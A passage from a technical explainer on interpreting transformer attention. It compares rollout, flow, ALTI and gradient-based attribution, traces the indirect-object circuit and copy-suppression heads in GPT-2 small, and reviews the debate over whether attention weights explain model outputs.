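| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the final layer, both methods did far better than raw attention. But the first layer's raw attention map reached 0.69, so it ranked the words almost as well as all six layers combined.

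In layer 1, rollout only halves the [CLS] row and adds 0.5 to the cell for [CLS] itself, so the other words keep their order. The drop in score from 0.69 to rollout's 0.32 must therefore come from that one cell, which suggests that the scores depend a good deal on how a method treats [CLS].

When Abnar and Zuidema measured importance with gradients instead, the final-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Raw attention in layer 1 had a correlation of 0.53, about the same as rollout in the final layer.

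The advantage nearly disappeared in a larger model. For DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, tested on the sentiment of 100 sentences, the three methods' final-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The standard deviations were about 0.2, so all three methods were poor guides to which words affected the output.

They also looked at how BERT fills in a hidden pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", rollout and flow both matched the model's preference between "his" and "her", but the final layer's raw attention did not. In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", only flow matched. Two sentences are weak evidence, but the second shows that rollout and flow can give different results for a single sentence even when their average scores are nearly the same.

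### What rollout assumes

Rollout takes only the attention weights from the model and assumes everything else. Its most consequential assumption is that the residual stream and attention each supply half of every updated vector. In BERT base, Kobayashi and colleagues found that other positions contributed only 18.8% on average. An equal split therefore underestimates how much of a word's own content remains after eleven layers, giving under 0.1% instead of about 10%.

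In the "key" example, lowering the attention share from 0.5 to 0.2 would change the rollout values to 0.18 for "key", 0.04 for "cabinets" and 0.79 for the verb position's own token. "Key" would still rank above "cabinets", but the estimated contribution of the two nouns to the verb position would fall by more than half.

A causal mask makes this error worse. The first position in a decoder can only attend to itself, so any share that rollout assigns to it stays there in all the layers below. Suppose the second position divides its attention evenly between itself and the first in every layer. If rollout weights attention and the residual connection equally, the second position keeps 75% of its own content per layer, leaving 3% after 12 layers and 0.01% after 32. If attention supplied only a tenth of each update, it would still have 19% after 32 layers. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models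 without a mask, and they warned that in decoders both methods would favour early tokens unless users first corrected for how many positions each token can attend to.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured how much this matters. They estimated attention's share in each layer of ten decoders from the lengths of the vectors involved, accounting for any cancellation between them. They compared the combined maps with gradient measurements of how strongly each position influences the prediction. They defined the mismatch as the average distance that influence would have to move along the text to make the two match, divided by the text's length.

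| Attention's share in each layer | Mean mismatch |
|---|---|
| All of the update (no residual stream) | 0.62 |
| Half | 0.60 |
| Measured | 0.09 |

In a text of 256 tokens, 0.60 corresponds to about 150 tokens and 0.09 to about 23. Using half was hardly better than ignoring the residual stream. The gradient profiles were typically U-shaped, with early and recent tokens having more influence than those in the middle.

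These profiles are averages over many texts, so they show where in a text influence tends to come from, not which words mattered in a particular prompt. Herasimchyk and colleagues also removed the content from some models' maps and added the effect of the value and output matrices to others. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the equal share, but it doesn't show that measured shares would make rollout reliable for a single sentence.

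Averaging the heads can also hide an important one. If one of eight heads gives "key" a weight of 0.88 and the other seven give it none, the average is 0.11, even if that one head determines the answer. Rollout can follow a single head by multiplying its map by the combined maps of the layers below, but those combined maps still average the heads in each lower layer.

Rollout also ignores the length of the vectors that attention moves, so it counts a sink with a short vector as a major source. It cannot record when a contribution lowered the answer's score, and, as Pascual and colleagues point out, it leaves out the feed-forward networks.

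### Two repairs

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that rollout gives the same picture whichever answer a person asks about. If a classifier scores a photograph for both "dog" and "cat", there is only one rollout for the two. Their method starts from one class and computes two numbers for each attention cell:

- The *gradient* shows whether a slightly larger weight would raise or lower that class's score.
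- The *relevance* comes from a value of 1 placed on the class and passed back through the model. Each layer divides what it receives among its inputs according to their contributions.

They multiply the two numbers, set negative results to zero, average over heads and add the identity matrix:

adjusted map = I + average over heads of (gradient × relevance)⁺

Multiplying the adjusted maps of all layers then gives a separate picture for each class. Heads that don't affect the class add nothing to the average, which addresses the problem of the one important head among eight. But the picture shows only evidence for the class, because the method discards the negative values.

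*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduces ALTI, which keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights with a measure based on vectors. ALTI writes the output of a layer's attention part at each position as a sum of vectors, one from each position it reads, plus a constant. The sum includes the position's own vector from the residual stream, so ALTI doesn't have to assume a share for it. The closer a vector is to the total, the more it counts.

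Suppose three positions supply the vectors (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (4, 2). ALTI measures length and distance by adding up the absolute values of the coordinates, so the total has length 6, and the three vectors lie at distances 2, 3 and 7 from it. Subtracting each distance from 6 gives 4, 3 and −1. ALTI sets the negative result to zero and divides each result by their sum, which gives shares of 0.57, 0.43 and 0. The third vector has a share of zero because it points away from the total, whereas norm-based analysis would count its length.

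Ferrando and colleagues tested several methods by removing the words each method ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They also tried keeping only those words, which should leave the probability nearly unchanged if the ranking is good. One of their tasks was verb agreement, which they tested with BERT.

| Method | Fall after removing top words (higher is better) | Fall after keeping only top words (lower is better) |
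|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.372 | 0.088 |

Integrated gradients, a standard method, averages gradients as the input changes from a neutral baseline to the actual text. Rollout did far worse than both integrated gradients and ALTI on the task where it had done well in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, so that success doesn't carry over even to another encoder. When the lengths of contributions were multiplied through the layers instead of ALTI's distances, the score on the first test was 0.273. ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the transformer, so it can't show which class a word supports.

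### Tests on decoders in 2026

Rollout does no better in current language models. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ranked the input tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several methods. For each method, they measured the probability of the correct next token with the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens set to zero, and again with only those tokens kept. The score is the average probability with the top tokens kept minus the average with them removed, so higher is better.

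| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention in the last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention over layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

On factual statements, rollout did worse than a random order. Its bias towards early tokens could be the reason, though Jantsch and colleagues didn't test this. Their own method, in the last row, came first on all three tasks. It starts from the vector that raises the score of the correct token and carries it backwards through every layer, including the feed-forward networks.

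The last layer did much better here than its critics might expect, beating integrated gradients on two of the three tasks. This is compatible with the experiments in which content arrives long before the last layer, because that layer may attend again to positions that earlier layers have already used. The test also uses only the last position's row, which excludes the rows that can't affect the answer.

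*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a flaw in an earlier test of this kind. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so it keeps more of the text when a method gives every word a high score. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 20 with scores from the gradient method DeepLIFT, and the random scores got the better result.

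Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same expected number of words, and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method was clearly best at finding a set of words sufficient for the prediction. Averaged over five datasets, last-layer attention scored 0.493 in one model, against 0.505 for the best method and 0.427 for random scores. In the other model, the figures were 0.461, 0.467 and 0.365. The methods generally beat random scores only when more than half the words were kept. When Huang and Chan instead removed the high-scoring words, last-layer attention was slightly worse than random in one model and slightly better in the other.

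Their comparison didn't include rollout. Together, the two studies suggest that last-layer attention can give a usable rough ranking of words in a decoder, and that rollout is a poor replacement for it. Without an ablation, there is little reason to trust either the attention-based or the gradient-based rankings to identify a short list of decisive words.

### When the model has written part of the input

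Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, so content from the question can also reach the answer through that text. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one run of the model to the next, and argues that their English meaning is not a faithful explanation of that computation.

This creates a new gap in the maps. Suppose the question contains 12 and 5, the model writes "12 + 5 = 17", and it later gives 17 as the answer. Rollout from the answer can assign most of the credit to the "17" in the reasoning, and it stops there because that token is now part of the input. Finding out why the model wrote "17" requires a second trace from the position that predicted it. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), the FlashTrace method automates this by repeating the trace a limited number of times, each time following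 the credit assigned to generated tokens further back.

In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trace attention from the question to the answer with a method called FlowTracer. They average the maps of the model's middle layers and treat each weight as a link from a token to the token that attends to it. Many links lead to text irrelevant to the answer, so they calculate how much of each token's influence can reach the answer and divide its outgoing links in proportion.

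For example, suppose a question token has links of 0.6 to step A, 0.3 to step B and 0.1 to the answer. Step A has a link of 0.5 to the answer, and step B has none. The amount that reaches the answer is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through A and 0.1 directly. FlowTracer therefore assigns 75% of the token's flow to the path through A and 25% to the direct link. Step B gets none, although the token's link to B is three times as strong as its direct link to the answer.

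To test the ranking, they stopped information from passing through 20% of the tokens while Qwen3-4B-Base solved school mathematics problems again.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Right answer became wrong, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

Flow clearly separates tokens that matter from ones that don't. The test didn't compare tracing whole routes with picking the most attended tokens, so it doesn't show that tracing is better. Dong and colleagues compared the two only when they used the scores to train models, and tracing had a modest advantage. For the smaller Qwen model at the shorter text length, average accuracy on mathematics problems was 39.4% with flow and 38.6% with attention alone. Attention from the middle layers also gave better training results than attention averaged over all layers.

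The high-flow tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names. This fits the earlier finding that vectors at punctuation marks hold much of the information from the preceding text, but it makes the map hard to interpret because a reader can't tell what information a bright full stop carries. FlowTracer also needs an answer in a definite place, which open-ended text doesn't have.

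It is also possible to trace a passage of reasoning without attention maps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that divides the passage into units and estimates how much each one affects the probability of the units that follow. It needs no access to the model's internals, and the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its rankings were more faithful than those of the alternatives tested.

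## High attention and its effect on the output

Attention weights are never negative, but a contribution can lower the score of the very word it comes from. If u is the vector that the unembedding uses to score a token, and the final rescaling is ignored, a head's direct effect on that token's score is:

effect on score = attention weight × (f(x) · u)

Suppose two heads both give "Mary" a weight of 0.6. For the first head, the dot product of f(x) with the vector for "Mary" is 5, so the head adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the score of "Mary". For the second, the dot product is −4, so the head subtracts 2.4. Their heatmaps show the same weight on "Mary" despite these opposite effects. GPT-2 small contains heads of both kinds, and they can attend to the same name in the same sentence.

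### One sentence, layer by layer

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". "Mary" is the expected answer because her name appears only once. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this type. The average difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

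They found 26 heads that do most of the work. Someone going through the heatmaps in order would see these patterns in the main ones:

| Heads | Row | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat |
| 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Signals the repeat by another route |
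| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | Steers later heads away from "John" |
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |

Heads 2.2 and 4.11 (the previous-token head from the specimen caption) have already stored at "went" the fact that "John" came before it. This is why the second "John" attends to "went", even though that attention looks like a mistake. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They usually help to predict that following token, but here their output mainly gives later heads the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some checks on this step.

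In layers 7 and 8, four heads give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51. These heads change the vector at "to" so that the queries of later heads match "John" less well. High attention to a token therefore doesn't always mean that a head makes that token more likely in the output.

The four heads pass on two pieces of information, the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the position information pointed to the other name, the logit gap fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model gave the repeated name the higher logit. When they switched only the information about the name's identity, the gap fell to 1.77. Both therefore affect the output, but position has the larger effect.

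Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, called name movers, then attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59 and copy her name to the output. The common reading of a heatmap works well for these three heads because, across 500 samples, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81.

### How path patching finds each head's effect

The last column of the table can't be read off the heatmaps. Wang and colleagues worked it out mainly with path patching, which replaces what one head sends along a chosen route and leaves its other routes alone. To measure the direct effect of head 9.9 on the output, the steps are:

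1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Save the outputs of all heads in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give 9.9 its output from the other sentence, and hold every other head at its original output. Let the feed-forward networks recompute.
3. Compare the logit gap between "Mary" and "John" with the original gap.

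The other heads' outputs can't change, so any change in the gap must come from what head 9.9 sends to the output, directly or through the feed-forward networks. Replacing the output of a name mover made the gap much smaller. Replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 made it larger, so these two heads normally shift the output away from the right answer.

The same method can test whether one head affects another. For the heads in layers 7 and 8, Wang and colleagues recorded the name movers' queries after the replacement, put those queries into a new run and recomputed everything that followed. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

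A separate measurement, the copy score, tests what a head would write if it attended only to a name. The calculation multiplies the vector at the name's position after the first layer's feed-forward network by the head's value and output matrices, then converts the result into token scores. The copy score is the percentage of samples in which the original name is among the five highest-scoring tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

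Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the result for heads 10.7 and 11.10 before ranking the tokens. The name was then in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. These heads read the name accurately but write it with the opposite sign.

The copy score doesn't use the attention weights, so it usefully complements a heatmap. But it uses vectors from near the bottom of the model, and by layer 9 or 11 the vector at "Mary" also holds content from other positions. A high copy score therefore needs support from a test on complete sentences, here path patching.

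### What head 11.10 seems to show

Suppose someone inspects only head 11.10 because it is in the final layer. The "Mary" cell in the bottom row is bright, and the model outputs "Mary", so they would probably conclude that the head's attention to "Mary" caused the output.

Head 11.10 lowers the score for "Mary", but the model chooses "Mary" anyway. Strengthening the head would probably make the model less confident in that choice.

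The 12 maps in the final layer wouldn't show the main cause of the output, because the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Averaging those 12 maps could be even more misleading. Head 11.10 would brighten the "Mary" column even though it pushes the output away from "Mary". Another final-layer head, 11.2, attends more to the first "John" and pushes the output towards "John".

### Why a head would suppress the right answer

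*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains most of what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score as the next word. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers may predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the first "love" and lowers the score for repeating it, which makes "war" more likely.

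They tested both parts of this account on the head's matrices. For 95.72% of tokens in the vocabulary, a query representing a prediction of the token matched that token's own key better than any other. For 84.70%, the token was among the ten that the head suppressed most when attending to it. These tests used simplified inputs, in which each position contained information about only one token.

McDougall and colleagues therefore also tested head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Removing everything from its direct effect except copy suppression changed the model's predictions 23.1% as much as removing the whole direct effect, so they credit copy suppression with 76.9% of the head's effect. They describe 11.10 as a second copy-suppression head but don't give a comparable figure for it.

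In the Mary sentence, the name movers in layer 9 have already raised the score of "Mary" when layer 10 runs. Head 10.7 responds by attending to "Mary" and lowering that score, though not by enough to change the answer. Head 11.10 can also respond to the output of head 10.0, which head 10.7 can't do because it is in the same layer as 10.0.

The bright cell in 11.10 is therefore partly a result of the model favouring "Mary". A reader could guess the answer correctly from this map but wrongly conclude that the attention made the model favour "Mary".

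Suppressing the answer worsens the prediction in this sentence, but head 10.7 improves GPT-2 small's overall predictions on ordinary text, where repeating an earlier word is often a mistake. McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. They found similar ones in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in the Pythia models.

### Heads that take over after an ablation

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once by replacing the heads' outputs with averages from sentences with unrelated names. The gap between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the name movers hardly matter.

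Other heads had compensated. Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads, which have little effect in a normal run but help to supply the answer when the name movers are removed. Four of them behave much like name movers, and the other four are more varied. The two negative heads together also lowered the score of "Mary" less than before, and 10.7 began to raise it.

McDougall and colleagues found two mechanisms behind this. With the name movers gone, "Mary" is no longer a strong prediction, so the negative heads attend to her less and suppress her less. This reduced suppression accounts for 39% of the compensation. The backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name movers are copying. When the copying stops, they attend to it more and copy it themselves.

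An ablation measures how well the rest of the model performs without a head, which can be very different from what the head contributes in a normal run. Path patching avoids this problem for direct effects because it holds the other heads fixed. The name movers supply most of the answer in a normal run, but the model can still produce it without them, so the two results for these heads don't conflict.

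The 26 heads are not a complete explanation either. They preserve 87% of the average gap when all other heads are ablated. But Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set they found from both left the two gaps 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the original gap of 3.56.

The circuit also doesn't explain every failure on such sentences. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 similar prompts, and it produced the right name in 79.7% of them. When the object was "the keys", it failed 93.3% of the time. This test is stricter than comparing two names, because the right name must score higher than every other token. An explanation of why the model prefers "Mary" to "John" therefore doesn't explain why it sometimes fails to produce "Mary".

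The names researchers give to heads may also fit only the sentences they studied. Earlier work on this task in another model, Pythia-160M, labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked that label on 150 general texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

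The argument over whether attention explains a model's output began with simpler models, before anyone had traced this circuit. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and the model computes its answer from the result. Like the early translation model with its single map, these models should be a favourable case for heatmaps.

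Jain and Wallace tested text classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They first compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.37. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging. They suspect the correlation was lower in the recurrent network because it mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector.

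"Attention is not Explanation" reports experiments that changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". A different set of weights highlighted "was", and the model still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output too. Diabetes diagnosis was a partial exception. When a patient's record indicated diabetes, changing the weights changed the output substantially, probably because a few words were decisive.

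Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the attention layer itself. Their classifiers had five or ten classes and used a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder (which mixes only nearby words) or no encoder. Some models had two attention layers, one over words and one over sentences, but they tested only the final one.

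In "Is Attention Interpretable?" (2019), Serrano and Smith set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but it left the predicted class unchanged in the vast majority of cases. This may be partly because several sentences in a document often support the same answer.

In a second test, Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention until the prediction changed, then did the same in order of gradient. In all 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without encoders, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing, and with later evidence that labels in deep transformer layers can be misleading. But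 mixing can't be the whole explanation, because Serrano and Smith measured the importance of the mixed vectors, not of the original words.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace altered the weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, while Jain and Wallace chose new ones separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. A two-class model's final score is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings of 179 words can produce it.

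They used the same kind of recurrent model, on two-class tasks only, and first checked whether the model needed attention. Giving every word the same weight hardly affected accuracy on two news datasets, so they excluded those from further tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

Next they trained a model to imitate the original's predictions while making its weights as different as possible. This worked, although the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. On film reviews, the new model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. The two models' weights differed by 0.405 on average, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

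Finally, they used weights from different sources to guide a simple classifier that processes each word without its context. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
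| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked best or nearly best on all four tasks, while the imitating model's weights did much worse on three of them. The learned weights therefore aren't arbitrary and contain information about which words are useful. But a word can be useful for a task in general without having determined a particular prediction, so the test doesn't show that the original model relied on the highlighted words.

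Jain and Wallace had already conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation, and that gradients aren't a perfect standard. The objection to freely chosen weights applies less to Serrano and Smith, who removed weights without searching for a set that would preserve the answer. But their intervention still produces weights that the model didn't compute.

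The remaining disagreement is largely about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter think the results leave room for attention as a plausible explanation, but anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) also investigated plausibility, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned why people worry about the faithfulness of attention when other methods for measuring a word's importance already exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) mentions later arguments that the answer depends heavily on the task.

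In GPT-2 small, the effect of high attention on the output also depends on the head. Attention to "Mary" is good evidence that head 9.9 raises the model's score for "Mary", but in head 11.10 it is evidence that the head lowers that score. A single verdict on whether attention explains the output would miss this difference.

### Bracket languages

Wiegreffe and Pinter asked for alternative weights that a model actually learns. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives an example with two-layer transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets. After "( [ ]", the only closing bracket allowed is ")". A simple program would keep a stack, which is a list of the brackets not yet closed, and check the most recent one, so a reader of the heatmap would expect attention to focus on "(".

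The trained models' second-layer attention typically didn't match this pattern. Under an assumption about the first layer, the paper proves that such a model can predict optimally at any length if and only if its attention meets a "balance" condition. Attention patterns can meet this condition whether or not they look like a stack. Different learned patterns can therefore solve the whole task, which goes beyond the earlier result that different weights can give one head the same output.

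A puzzling map is therefore not evidence that the model has failed to learn the rule. The "myopic" methods in the paper's title examine one component at a time, as reading a single heatmap does. When the researchers encouraged more balanced attention during training, the models handled longer sequences better. So the patterns matter, even though they may not resemble the procedure a person would use.

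### Increasing attention on purpose

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested whether language models handle context better when they attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. They added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer, before the softmax. The largest constant, 2.0, multiplies each of these tokens' exponentiated scores by about 7.4.

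The change raised average attention to these positions by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These percentages are relative to small starting values, not shares of total attention. Dangal and Shakya checked the increase only for tokens five places back.

| Model | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
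| OPT-1.3B | Some improvement at short distances, some harm at longer ones, about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Harm, but from only two runs |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's computation more than driving it. Their evidence is weak. They report the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define as the fall in attention with distance. If they used the same measure here, they measured changes in attention rather than improvements in predictions.

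Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose attention falls more slowly with distance are better at retrieving a name from earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. The right name ranked above three distractors in 58.5% of trials for LLaMA and 84.0% for OPT. They say this contradicts what the fall in attention would predict, but OPT kept more of its attention and did better. A stronger argument for their view is that both models retrieved names more often at 80 tokens than at 10, although attention was much lower. However, the spacing between the facts also changed, so distance wasn't the only difference.

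Even with a clear measure of behaviour, adding the same constant in every head could hide the effects of individual heads. In the Mary sentence, increasing attention to "Mary" in head 9.9 would raise the score for "Mary", and increasing it in head 11.10 would lower that score, so the two changes could cancel out even though both heads affect the answer. Changing the attention of one head at a time and recording the score of a particular answer would be more informative.

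## Choosing layers and heads to inspect

Mistral-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single prompt produces 1,024 attention maps, and researchers have to choose which heads to test individually. Some pick maps that look clear, and others average many maps together. A third approach is to score every head for a known pattern, and a fourth is to change heads and measure the effect on the output.

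### Choosing by look

Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish (2026), in *When Geometry Aligns*, show maps from head 0 of one block of a vision transformer. They say they chose this head after a preliminary inspection because its patterns were compact, stayed on foreground objects and matched regions a person would recognise. That choice is reasonable for illustrating how mirroring the model's internal vectors moves the bright area to the other side of the picture, but readers can't tell from it how typical the head is.

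The more maps someone looks through, the more likely they are to find a convincing one by chance. If one head in 50 produces a sensible-looking map for unrelated reasons, a search through 144 heads will turn up about three.

Choosing heads by how their heatmaps look also favours those with narrow attention. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares heads in Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B that retrieve information from far back in a text. On an input of about 64,000 tokens, 90% of head 43.31's attention fell on just 21 tokens, while the same share of head 24.25's attention was spread over 24,621. The first head's heatmap would have a few bright cells and the second's would look almost blank, although both heads score highly for long-range retrieval.

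### Choosing by average

As with rollout, averaging the heads can hide a specialized head. If one of a layer's eight heads gives a word a weight of 0.9 and the other seven give it 0.02 each, the average is 0.13. The averaged map would look the same if all eight heads gave the word 0.13. Keeping the largest weight across heads in each cell would preserve the 0.9, but also every head's attention sinks.

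Averages are more useful for choosing which rows to inspect. In *RECAP*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) study models that reason at length about an image. For each generated token, they add up the attention weight on the image, average it over all heads in the middle third of the layers, and compare the result with the average for the previous 16 tokens. If the earlier average was 0.10 and the new value is 0.25, the relative rise is (0.25 − 0.10)/0.10 = 1.5. Blocking attention to the image at the tokens with the largest rises lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on average across three models, compared with 1.2 points at other tokens picked at random.

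Kang and colleagues broke the peaks down by head and found that ten heads in each model, at most 4% of the total, carried at least 53% of the signal. Setting the output of these heads to zero reproduced most of the loss in accuracy. Their own training method partly caused this concentration, since the ten heads' share in one model rose from 34% before that training to 54% after it. Most of the ten heads were in the middle third of the layers, but the average used to find the peaks was also taken from those layers.

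Averaging attention over whole layers can hide the depth at which useful reading happens. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded where every head of Mistral-7B put its attention in 2,048-token passages from four novels. Attention sinks received 60% of the weight. Content words at least 65 tokens back received 18–19% of the remaining weight in every group of layers, so all depths look alike by this measure.

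Oskin then searched for heads that point to an earlier occurrence of the current token, where copying the token that followed it predicts the model's next token. Oskin chose the 16 best heads on half of the novels and repeated the search on the other half. Thirteen heads were in both sets, all in layers 15 to 22.

### Induction and retrieval scores

A pattern score measures how closely a head's attention matches a known behaviour. The induction score used by Luger and colleagues is the average weight a head gives from the second occurrence of a token to the token that followed the first. In "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage, and Ada", the relevant cell is in the row for the second "Ada" and the column for "Lovelace". If a head gives three such cells weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, its induction score is 0.6.

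The induction score counts only exact repeats. In a poem, one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Luger and colleagues traced the match to features for the shared vowel sound, and found that the head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. This cell doesn't add to the head's score because "gleam" hadn't appeared before. Other heads match a word with its translation, its opposite or a related family term, such as "aunt" with "uncle".

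To measure retrieval scores, researchers plant a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts a score by Wu and colleagues (2024). A head scores 1 for a generated token if its largest attention weight falls on the same token in the planted sentence, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the planted sentence gives the password as "heron", and the model is about to generate "heron". A head scores 1 if its largest weight is 0.4, on "heron". It scores 0 if it gives 0.5 to the first token and 0.4 to "heron", even though the weight on the password is the same. Wu and colleagues' version also divides by the length of the planted sentence, so a head that copies three tokens of a four-token sentence scores 0.75.

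Zhou and colleagues score heads by how much attention they give, instead of using the all-or-nothing step. They put the same passage near the beginning and the end of a long document, then add up the weight that each token in the later copy gives to the earlier copy. The head's score is the average of these sums, so if the later copy has two tokens with sums of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.4. This score counts any attention to the earlier copy, whether or not the model outputs a word from it. Two studies can therefore use the term "retrieval heads" for different sets of heads.

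A head can also score high just because it attends to a fixed position. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looks for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, as "river" does in "river bank". A head that always attends to the previous token would score high on such phrases, so the researchers subtracted each head's general attention to the previous token. In a model with 410 million parameters, 11 heads still attended significantly more to the clarifying word, after a correction for the number of heads and training stages tested.

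A score's definition is also worth checking, because its name may not show what it measures. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, rates the "importance" of heads in TinyLlama and finds the highest values in layers 8–16 of 22. The rating uses the position to which a head gives the largest weight in each of 500 maths problems. It is the entropy of these positions, which measures how much they vary, plus half of the information they share with the positions picked by each other head in the layer. A head that always picks the same position has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that picks two positions equally often has 1 bit.

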